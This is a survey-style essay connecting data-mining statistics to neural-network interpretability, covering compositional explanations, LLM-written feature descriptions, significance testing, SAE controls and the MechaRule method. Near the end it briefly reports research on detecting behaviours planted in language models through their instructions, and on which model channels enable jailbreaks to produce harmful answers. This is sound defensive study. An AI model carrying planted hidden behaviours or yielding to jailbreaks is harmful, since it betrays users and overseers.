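*Turning CARTwheels* (Ramakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) introduced a related task, redescription mining, which is the search for groups of records that can be described in two different vocabularies. In one of the paper's examples, the countries with declared nuclear weapons and a defence budget above $30 billion are the United States, the United Kingdom and France. These are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council without a history of communism. A pair of descriptions is accepted if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold.

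A description of a unit is a redescription with one side fixed at "this unit is active". According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' slides on *redescription mining*, fixing one side turns the task into classification where the classifier must be a readable rule.

Redescription mining normally searches for both descriptions in a pair. The CARTwheels algorithm grows a decision tree in one vocabulary, then grows a second tree in the other vocabulary to match the first tree's leaves. It continues by regrowing each tree in turn to match the other. *Fast Redescription Mining Using Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2024) starts from pairs of single attributes that match and extends them. Its input is two tables about the same entities. For example, one table might record the teeth of the species living at each place, and the other the climate there.

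A table of activations and a table of concepts for the same images would fit this format. The search could then return a pair such as "units 3 and 8 are active" and "water but not sky". This would help under superposition, where a concept may have no unit of its own, so a search for descriptions of single units could miss it.

### Compositional explanations

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units in image classifiers with logical formulas. They built on Network Dissection, a 2017 method that labels each unit with the one concept that fits it best. Their procedure needs images annotated to show where each concept appears. One widely used collection, Broden, has 1,198 concepts, including colours, objects and scenes.

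1. Make a mask for each concept, with a 1 for every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 for every other pixel.
2. Run the images through the network and enlarge the unit's activations to the size of the image. Mark the pixels with the highest activations, usually the top 0.5% over the whole collection. These form the unit's mask.
3. Calculate the IoU of the unit's mask with every concept's mask, and keep the best few concepts.
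4. Combine each of these with every other concept using AND, OR and AND NOT. Score the new formulas and again keep the best few.
5. Repeat step 4 up to a maximum length, often three concepts, and return the best formula found.

This is a beam search, which extends only a handful of candidates at each step. The example above shows why combining concepts helps. Suppose the 38 active images with concept B include the 20 that A misses. "A OR B" then covers all 100 active images and at most 122 others, so its IoU is at least 0.45, which is higher than the IoU of either concept alone.

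Mu and Andreas found that many units in an image classifier responded to combinations of concepts that made sense to people, while others responded to unrelated concepts. They also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, where many units responded to shallow cues, such as particular words. Units with better-fitting formulas tended to go with more accurate predictions in the image classifier but less accurate ones in the language network. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to construct inputs that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. Unlike measuring overlap, this checks a consequence of the description on new inputs.

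### Provably best formulas

With 1,198 concepts and three operators, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, counting different orders separately. A plain beam search scores about 54,000 of them, so it can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find it.

For each unfinished formula, the search calculates an upper bound on the IoU of any formula that could be built from it. IoU equals the number of active pixels covered, divided by all active pixels plus the inactive pixels covered. Adding AND or AND NOT can only remove pixels from a formula. In the example with images, narrowing concept B could at best remove its two inactive images and keep all 38 active ones, which gives 38/100 = 0.38. Once the search has found "A OR B" with an IoU of 0.45, it can skip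 every formula that only narrows B. Adding OR can bring in new pixels, so for those formulas the bound includes the most active pixels that the remaining concepts could add.

The search continues with the formula that has the highest bound and discards any whose bound is below a score that another formula is already guaranteed to reach. For the image classifier ResNet, it calculated bounds for 128 million candidates per unit but exact scores for only 47 on average. This took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the plain beam search. Beam search took two minutes when La Rosa and Gilpin used part of the same calculation to speed it up.

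| Network | Formulas from beam search that were not optimal | Average IoU of these formulas | Average IoU of the optimal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Optimal search improves IoU only slightly over beam search, but it can change the meaning of the explanation. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the collection shows a ball pit there. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

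An optimal description can still be a poor one. The optimal formulas for DenseNet in the table average an IoU of only 0.041, barely above the 0.04 below which La Rosa and Gilpin treat units as uninterpretable. The guarantee of optimality also holds only for the chosen images, concepts, operators and formula length. If a unit responds to something outside the list of concepts, even the optimal formula will describe it wrongly.

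Subgroup discovery had used the same kind of bound since the 1990s. Wrobel's "optimistic estimate" assumes that a narrower version of a group could keep its full size while every record in it had the target. For concept B, the bound is 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036. Concept A has a WRAcc of 0.060, so once the search has found A, it can drop every narrower version of B. Grosskreutz, Rüping and Wrobel later worked on tighter bounds in *Tight Optimistic Estimates for Fast Subgroup Discovery*. Wrobel noted the connection to A*, a classic search algorithm in artificial intelligence, and La Rosa and Gilpin's search is of the same type. They cite no work on subgroup discovery. Their problem is harder in one respect, because subgroup descriptions typically use only AND, while adding a condition with OR can make a formula match more inputs instead of fewer.

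### Descriptions written by language models

Concept masks require someone to choose and annotate the concepts in advance. In 2023, OpenAI researchers removed this requirement for text by asking GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received excerpts on which a unit was strongly active and wrote a short description. The researchers tested the description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the unit's activation on each token of other excerpts, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that the correlation was 0.8 or more for only about 1,000 of 307,200 units.

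Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are easier to describe than ordinary units. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe each feature from 40 excerpts with the active tokens marked, and these descriptions scored much higher than those of ordinary units. They argue that a description should work as a yes/no classifier, as it does in subgroup discovery. In their **detection** test, a language model uses the description to judge whether each of 200 excerpts activates the feature. Half of them do. In **fuzzing**, the model judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection.

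Because detection uses equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, its score is the average of two shares: the active excerpts that the judge accepts and the inactive ones it rejects. For concepts A and B above, this average would be 83% and 69%. The order is the same as under WRAcc, and this is no coincidence. If t is the share of inputs on which a unit is active, then

WRAcc = t × (1 − t) × (share of active inputs that fit − share of inactive inputs that fit)

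For a given unit and dataset, t is fixed, so the two measures always rank descriptions in the same order. The move from concept masks to free text therefore also replaced IoU with a measure that penalizes broad descriptions far less.

The difference can be huge because a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, as Paulo and colleagues note. If a feature is active in 0.01% of excerpts, and a description fits 90% of those excerpts and 10% of the others, the description's detection score is 90%. In a million excerpts, however, it would fit 90 active ones and 99,990 inactive ones, which gives an IoU of about 0.001. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs improvement.

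A description also depends on the examples used to write it. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker ones, while those based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

No single description fits a polysemantic unit well. Subgroup discovery normally returns the best k groups rather than one, and some methods remove near-duplicates. Feldhus and Kopf describe PRISM, a comparable 2025 method for free text that can give one feature several descriptions.

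A description of a feature's inputs also need not match its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose inputs have no simple description, but which makes the model write words about reputation when they activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They therefore also tested descriptions against the text the model produced after an intervention. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor description of the inputs does not mean a feature is meaningless.

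### The cost of free text

Free text gave mechanistic interpretability (MI) an unlimited vocabulary and made it possible to describe features in bulk. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features would cost about $200, testing the descriptions by detection about $5,900, and testing them by the older method of predicting activations at least $36,000.

When researchers moved from formulas to natural-language descriptions, they lost the exact link between a description and the inputs it covers. A formula over concept masks covers a definite set of pixels, so anyone can recompute its IoU, and a search can prove that no formula on the list scores higher. Another language model has to decide which inputs fit a sentence such as "legal language, often in a formal context". Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may then reflect that model's skill at recognising patterns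 rather than the quality of the description. The wording also varies with the prompt and with the model that writes it, which makes it hard to tell whether two features do the same thing.

### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried to recover some of this precision with a small formal language. Its name comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. The language has three basic elements:

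- A **symbol** matches an exact string. `[:symbol 54:]` matches "54".
- A **lexeme** matches all forms of a word. `[:lexeme expect:]` matches "expects" and "expected".
- A **field** matches anything in a category. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Components such as `field` and `symbol` can follow one another, be alternatives or be optional, and a context can restrict them to a topic. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that is active on times such as "8 p.m.".

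Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, both in this language and in free text, and then judge the descriptions. They tested 100 features per layer. The table compares semantic regexes with the better of two free-text methods. Higher is better throughout.

| Average score (free text / semantic regex) | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features per layer | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features per layer |
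|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: does text written from the description activate the feature? | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Purity: are the excerpts that fit really active ones? | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Effect on output: does the description fit what the model writes when the feature is strengthened? | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

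They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. That holds for clarity, but the regexes scored lower on the other measures in all three cases. When the stronger GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini on a sample of GPT-2 features, detection was still 0.86 against 0.82. The comparison is not quite even, because the model saw 20 examples when writing free text and only 10 when writing a regex. It also had to learn the regex language from a short definition and a few examples, and it sometimes made mistakes both when writing regexes and when judging them.

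When Boggust and colleagues generated descriptions from different samples of the same feature's data, the regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods. This consistency makes duplicate features easier to find, although two sentences can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. The fixed structure also lets researchers compare whole layers by counting the elements in their regexes. Later layers needed longer descriptions with more categories and fewer word forms.

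In one study, 24 AI practitioners read descriptions of features, written either as a regex or as free text. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of the 12 features, participants separated activating phrases from near misses at least as well with a regex as with free text. Both descriptions of every feature were accurate, so the study compares the formats but doesn't show how well typical descriptions work. Short descriptions sometimes misled participants. Given only `[:field days of the week:]`, many wrote a single word such as "Monday", but the feature responded strongly only to days within sentences.

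Semantic regexes restore only part of the automatic checking that was lost with free-text descriptions. A computer can check a symbol without a judge, except for details the language leaves open, such as capitalization. Fields and contexts still need a judge, and the judgment can be difficult. Boggust and colleagues mention a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Describing it as `[:field musician:]` wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate it. By contrast, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conditions for single weights are Python functions, so a computer can determine exactly where each one holds.

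## Telling real patterns from chance ones

A search through 15 billion formulas will find some that fit a unit by accident. Every large search has this problem. One layer of LLaMA-3 8B has 8.4 million pairs of units. If no units were connected and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, each test would have a 5% chance of reporting a connection that does not exist, and the researcher would make about 420,000 false discoveries. Even 100 independent tests would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false discovery.

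### Rules in random data

Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, measured how badly this affects pattern mining. Webb generated 100 tables of 10,000 records, each with 100 yes/no variables that were independent of one another, so any rule found in them was false. A mining program searched each table for the 1,000 strongest rules with up to four conditions on the left side, and found 1,000 in every table. It still found 1,000 when Webb excluded redundant rules, and when every rule had to pass a significance test at the 5% level.

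Some of these rules looked credible, with confidence as high as 62%, although the true value was always 50%. Agrawal and colleagues had used a minimum support threshold to exclude rules based on too little data, but some of the false rules held in more than 2,600 records.

### Correcting for the whole search

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level, say 5%, by the number of tests. The chance of one or more false discoveries is then at most 5%, even if the tests depend on each other.

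Webb's main point is that a program has to correct for the number of rules it could have found. Some programs test only the rules that already look strong, and correct for the number they test. This is too lenient, because a search through many rules is likely to turn up some that look strong by chance. For the random tables, the program could have found 12.3 billion rules, so a rule has to pass at a level of 0.05 divided by 12.3 billion, or 4 × 10⁻¹². Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen credit Webb with this point in *Expect the Unexpected* and discuss the same problem in subgroup discovery.

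Webb notes that patterns can pass such a strict test, although researchers seem to have assumed that none could. With enough data, the correction makes the test only slightly harder to pass. If two units are each active on half of 10,000 inputs, we would expect both to be active on 2,500 by chance. To pass a single test at the 5% level, they must both be active on about 2,540. Correcting for 8.4 million pairs raises this only to about 2,640.

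Webb's other remedy is holdout testing:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Search the first part with any method, without a correction.
3. Test the resulting patterns on the second part.
4. Correct only for the number of patterns tested in step 3.

With 1,000 patterns, the level in step 4 is 0.00005, far less strict than 4 × 10⁻¹², but each step has only part of the data. Webb also uses Holm's procedure, which accepts more patterns than Bonferroni with the same guarantee. It sorts the patterns by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real connection. It then compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, accepting patterns until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni accepts only the first pattern, while Holm accepts all three.

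A test should also count a rule as false if one of its conditions is irrelevant. If people who buy tea buy coffee more often, the rule {tea, footwear} → coffee will also hold more often than chance predicts, even if footwear has nothing to do with either. Webb therefore requires every condition in a rule to raise the rule's confidence. Without this requirement, one real link between two units in a layer of 4,096 could produce 4,094 rules with an irrelevant third unit.

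ExplaiNN's code length includes a correction of this kind, because naming a rule takes more bits when there are more possible rules. By a standard result in information theory, if all the units are independent, the chance that any set of rules shortens a lossless description by ten bits or more is below one in 1,000.

### Leaving out patterns that are too rare

Thirty yes/no columns allow more than a billion combinations, which makes the Bonferroni correction very strict. *Statistical significance of combinatorial regulations* (Terada and colleagues, 2013) introduced the limitless-arity multiple-testing procedure (LAMP), which counts fewer combinations while keeping the correction's guarantee. Terada and colleagues wanted to detect groups of transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes and often work together in groups of more than three. LAMP sets no limit on the size of a group.

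LAMP uses the fact that a very rare pattern can never be significant. Suppose a language model makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and a researcher looks for combinations of attention patterns that accompany errors. The strongest possible evidence against a combination is that every prediction with it was wrong. For a combination that occurs λ times, the p-value in a standard test (Fisher's exact test) therefore cannot be lower than

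C(n₁, λ) / C(N, λ)

as *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* explains. Here N is 1,000 and n₁, the number of errors, is 100.

| Occurrences of the combination | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.00097 |
| 4 | 0.000095 |
| 5 | 0.0000091 |

Suppose 5,000 of the billion combinations occur at least five times. Correcting for these 5,000 gives a significance level of 0.00001. A combination that occurs four times or fewer cannot reach this level, so it cannot become a false discovery and the correction can leave it out. Correcting for all billion combinations would make the level over 200,000 times stricter. LAMP finds the right minimum support automatically, using itemset mining to count the combinations that meet it.

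LAMP's exclusions are consistent with Webb's rule about counting the whole search space. LAMP leaves out combinations because they are rare, which one can establish without knowing which predictions were wrong. Leaving out combinations because they seem unrelated to errors would bias the test.

The method saves a lot only if most combinations are rare. That is likely for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but not for ordinary units that are each active on half of all inputs. The saving also shrinks as the data grow, because more combinations occur often enough to count.

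### Swap randomization

Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, compare the results of a search with results from shuffled versions of the same table. Their shuffle keeps the total of every row and every column. Each swap takes two rows and two columns in which the 1s lie on one diagonal and the 0s on the other, and exchanges them. This table shows one swap in the loan data, between applicants 2 and 5 and units B and D:

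| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | **1 → 0** | 0 | **0 → 1** | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | **0 → 1** | 1 | **1 → 0** | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

The totals stay the same, but the support of {A, B} falls from 3 to 2 and that of {A, D} rises from 2 to 3. The full procedure is:

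1. Try random swaps until the table is well mixed. In most of Gionis and colleagues' tests, about as many attempts as there are 1s in the table were enough.
2. Produce many shuffled tables in this way, for example 500.
3. Run the same search on each.
4. Count the shuffled tables with a result at least as extreme as the original one. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by the number of shuffled tables plus 1.

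A simpler shuffle would rearrange each column separately, but then every row would have about the same number of 1s. Gionis and colleagues show why this matters with two tables in which items X and Y occur together in the same 60 rows. In the first table, these rows are ordinary. Across 1,000 shuffled versions that kept both row and column totals, X and Y never occurred together more than 59 times, so the link looks real (p = 0.001). In the second table, the 60 rows contain almost every item, and X and Y occurred together 63 times on average in the shuffled versions. They occur together only because both appear in these nearly full rows. Similarly, if some inputs activate many units, those units will all seem connected. INSIDE-GNN's background model also accounts for this, since it starts from row and column totals.

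The next table shows the number of frequent itemsets with at least two items in real data, and the average number after each kind of shuffle.

| Data | Original | After swaps | After shuffling each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in research abstracts | 1,128 | 1,005 | 699 |
| Courses taken by students | 9,687 | 442 | 149 |
| Fossil species at different sites | 2,828 | 267 | 228 |
| Supermarket baskets | 1,384 | 1,616 | 860 |
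| Clicks on a news site | 1,436 | 5,645 | 266 |

The course and fossil data contain real structure by this test. The supermarket baskets, the kind of data for which Agrawal and colleagues invented association rules, contain little structure beyond the popularity of the products and the size of the baskets. On average, 88% of their frequent itemsets were still frequent after the swaps. The news site data have fewer frequent itemsets than expected by chance, which suggests that many of the site's pages tend not to occur together.

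Swapping is fast enough for activation data. Swapping a table with 10 million 1s took 13 minutes on a computer of the time, and an SAE with 32 active features per token produces about that many 1s in 330,000 tokens.

Testing millions of itemsets one by one is harder. With 500 shuffled tables, no p-value can be below 1/501, and correcting for 8.4 million pairs would take at least 168 million tables. In 1998, Megiddo and Srikant proposed avoiding this problem by testing the search as a whole. They raised the thresholds until fewer than 5% of random tables produced any rule, then applied the same thresholds to the real data.

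### Probes and the dead salmon

Language model researchers ran into the same problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the probe may have learned much of the task itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

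In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always have label 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a network would not have learned to represent them. If a probe does almost as well on random labels as on parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the network represents them.

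*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues for statistical tests throughout interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested.

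Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomly initialized version of BERT, a language model. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many directions in its activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A correction for multiple tests removes such correlations, but a probe can still predict sentiment from a random network better than by guessing, because the network preserves some information about its input words.

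They therefore compare a trained network with 100 randomized ones, using the same formula for the p-value as swap randomization.

| Property to predict | Model | Result against guessing | Result against randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
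| Location of a place | Pythia-160m | Even the input embeddings are far better | The last layers are clearly better |

In the location test, the randomized networks kept the trained embeddings. These alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so most of the location information a probe recovers from later layers was already in the embeddings.

The comparison shows what the trained layers add rather than what a layer contains. A word's part of speech may be easy to read from every layer of BERT because most words have a usual one. The sentiment result is also weaker than it may seem, because the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a test with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might have found a significant difference.

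### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of check to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix, with or without the trained embeddings
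- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

The last version is a negative control, because the model receives different inputs even for two occurrences of the same word. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features and was then given Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped, while scores from the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model. Fuzzing scores alone are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

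The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer. A feature that responds only to the word "cheese" is easy to describe and scores well, but it requires no learning, since even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. The problem lies in the score, which does not reward abstract features over trivial ones. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

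### Different features from different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. They then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of another to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times, where 1 means the same direction.

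By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

The shared features are too similar to be chance matches. Two random directions in Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, and the best match among 33,000 random directions would reach only about 0.15.

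Features that are not shared between SAEs may still be real. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87, although its closest match had a similarity of only 0.10. Different SAEs may divide the same activations in different ways, much as they split broad features into narrower ones. Krimp also found more than one good set of itemsets for the same data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

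Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strengths than for top-k SAEs.

Neither control replaces the other, because a feature for a single common word could appear with every seed and also in a random network, while a feature that training created might appear with only one seed. Since all the SAEs were trained on the same data, agreement between them does not show that a feature will generalize to new text.

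### What ablation adds

Ablation shows that a part of the network affects the output, which pattern mining usually cannot show. But it does not correct for a search through many parts. Suppose a researcher ablates 10,000 features in turn on 50 prompts and reports the one with the largest average effect. Even if no feature has any effect on average over all prompts of this kind, the largest of the 10,000 averages will typically be almost four standard errors above zero. Tested alone, it would have a p-value of about 0.00006. The researcher would be right that the feature affected the output on those 50 prompts, but wrong to conclude that it matters for such prompts in general.

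The remedy, as with Webb's, is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work on single weights, the share of Pythia-70m weights whose descriptions passed testing fell by a factor of 30 when the test used new text.

More data cannot help when several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network in which two units, here P and Q, each copy the same yes/no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is active. With Q switched off, P alone gives the right output, and vice versa. A search for a minimal circuit can therefore return either unit, and testing more inputs will not decide between them. That takes a different intervention, such as activating P when the input is "no". The output then becomes "yes", which a circuit containing only Q does not predict. The only circuit that passes both tests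 contains P and Q. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

### Which remedies suit activations

Itemset mining usually starts from independent yes/no records, but activations are real numbers, and neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other.

| Remedy | Real-valued activations | Dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | Works with any valid test | Works only if the test allows for the dependence |
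| Holdout testing | Works with any valid test | Works if one splits and tests by document |
| LAMP | Needs yes/no values | Works if each document counts as one record |
| Swap randomization | Needs yes/no values | Gives p-values that are too low |
| Comparison with random networks | Works | Works, since every network reads the same text |

Treating tokens as independent can cause serious errors. Suppose that in a text of 100,000 tokens, two features are each active throughout one 200-token passage, and the passages overlap by half. The features are then active together on 100 tokens. If tokens were independent, the expected number would be 0.4, and swap randomization would lead to the same error because it scatters each feature's activity over the whole text. But two passages placed at random have about a 0.4% chance of overlapping, so among 8.4 million such pairs, more than 30,000 would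 overlap by chance. Shuffling whole passages would avoid this error, but it would no longer keep the row totals exactly.

LAMP has a more basic limitation because it depends on a smallest possible p-value for each level of support, and support has no direct equivalent for real numbers. *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* addresses how to extend this line of work to real-valued data. Most SAE features are exactly zero on any token, so one can also reduce their values to yes or no and apply LAMP unchanged.

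Holdout testing transfers most easily to neural networks. It works with any search method, including SAEs and circuit discovery, and text for a second test is easy to get, so splitting the data is a much smaller loss than it would be in a medical study with a few hundred patients.

Neural networks also allow comparisons that shopping data do not. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomizing only one block of layers, or rotating a layer's activations at random. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations but mixes the units, so researchers can use it to test whether single units are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. It is not a useful check on claims that a linear probe finds some property in a layer, because an unrestricted linear probe can undo the rotation.

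## Symbolic rules tied to the internals of language models

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to combine ablation with readable rules. Ablation can show that a part of a network matters, but not on which inputs. A readable rule can describe those inputs, but ordinary rule extraction rarely links the rule to any part of a language model.

### MechaRule

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. The method finds single parts of a model whose removal changes the model's behaviour and produces a rule for when this happens. They call these parts neurons, but in their experiments each is a channel, one of the numbers a feedforward layer outputs, which combines the activations of many units.

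The paper opens by citing Agrawal and colleagues' work on association rules. It aims to fill a gap in rule extraction and another in mechanistic interpretability. Rule extraction produces compact rules, but they have no connection to a language model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability finds parts of the model that have causal effects, but it often depends on hypotheses and labels that researchers write by hand.

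There are two main tasks. In arithmetic, the model has to solve problems with two whole numbers below 300. In jailbreaking, the question is whether an altered prompt gets the model to give a harmful answer that it should refuse. MechaRule has four stages:

1. **Find rules for success and failure.** A language model compares inputs on which the tested model succeeded and failed, then proposes yes/no conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3". A program must be able to check each condition. An algorithm called RuleSHAP combines the conditions into rules.
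2. **Reduce the work.** For each rule, choose a small, varied sample of inputs that fit it and inputs that don't. A gradient-based estimate of each channel's influence, EAP-IG, produces a shortlist.
3. **Search for influential channels** by removing them in groups.
4. **Write a rule for each channel found.** RuleSHAP runs again, this time to predict on which inputs removing the channel changes the outcome.

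RuleSHAP trains a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and turns every path through a tree into a rule. It favours conditions with high SHAP values, which measure how much each condition contributes to the prediction on average. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) tested RuleSHAP on 14 rules planted in language models through their instructions. On average, the top-ranked rule was correct in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit, the method RuleSHAP extends.

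MechaRule joins several of these rules with OR, adding a rule only if it raises the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of the whole combination. The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Suppose that removing a channel changes the answer to 100 of 1,000 problems. A rule that picks out 100 problems, 73 of them correctly, has an MCC of 0.70, the minimum that Sovrano and colleagues require of a good rule.

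### Group testing by ablation

Removing a channel here means fixing it at its average value while the model generates its answer. For arithmetic with the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, the shortlist of candidates included all 43,008 channels in the model's 28 layers.

MechaRule first removes all the candidate channels in a layer together. It stops testing the group if the results give confidence that the removal changes fewer than 20% of outcomes, both for inputs that fit the rule and for those that don't. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half the same way, down to single channels. If only one of 1,024 channels matters, this takes 21 tests, compared with 1,024 if each channel were tested separately. With k influential channels among N, the number of tests grows in proportion to k × log(N/k) + k.

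MechaRule skips a group when a larger group containing it has no effect. Apriori prunes in the opposite direction, skipping an itemset when a smaller one inside it is too rare.

This shortcut is safe only if every group that contains an influential channel also has a clear effect. Sovrano and colleagues call this pattern "overtopping", in which a few strong channels dominate their group and change many of the same outcomes. The pattern may not occur. Suppose one channel raises the score of the right answer and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing the first alone makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it right. The search would drop the pair without testing the first channel alone. The number of tests also stays low only if groups without an influential channel have little effect. If many weak effects add up, the search takes longer.

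Sovrano and colleagues checked the group search on one rule per setting by removing every candidate individually. The group search needed only 2.14% as many ablations and found 791 of the 1,198 influential channels, including 129 of the 133 strongest (the 97% reported in the abstract). It found 79% of the influential channels, including all of the strongest, when removal turned success into failure, but only 11% when removal turned failure into success. Overtopping therefore seems common when an ablation destroys a behaviour the model has learned, but it is not a general property of language models.

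### What MechaRule found

The table shows the arithmetic results. A rule counts as good if it has an MCC of at least 0.70 on problems held out from the search and applies to at least 0.5% of problems.

| Model | Problems solved | Channels found | Channels with a good rule | Right answers that some removal makes wrong | Wrong answers that some removal makes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
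| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

The jailbreaking runs involved 1,749 channels and 399 good rules. For nearly every successful jailbreak, removing at least one of the channels prevented the harmful answer. The reverse change was much less common. For Qwen2-7B, the two tasks shared only nine channels.

The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The abstract describes them as the effect of ablating the channels, but the measure counts an answer as changed if ablating any single channel changes it. If each of 40 channels changed a random 20% of answers, only about one answer in 7,500 would stay the same in every ablation. Many channels did not need to reach 20% to be kept, because MechaRule keeps a channel unless it can rule out an effect of that size. It kept one that changed at most 11% of the sampled answers. For GPT-J,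 the 100% also refers only to the 2% of problems that the model solved.

The rules provide more specific evidence, because they have to predict which answers will change. For Qwen2-7B, 114 channels had a good rule on the held-out problems, but only 41 did when MechaRule chose and scored the rules on all problems. This is puzzling, because rules usually fit the data used to choose them better than new data.

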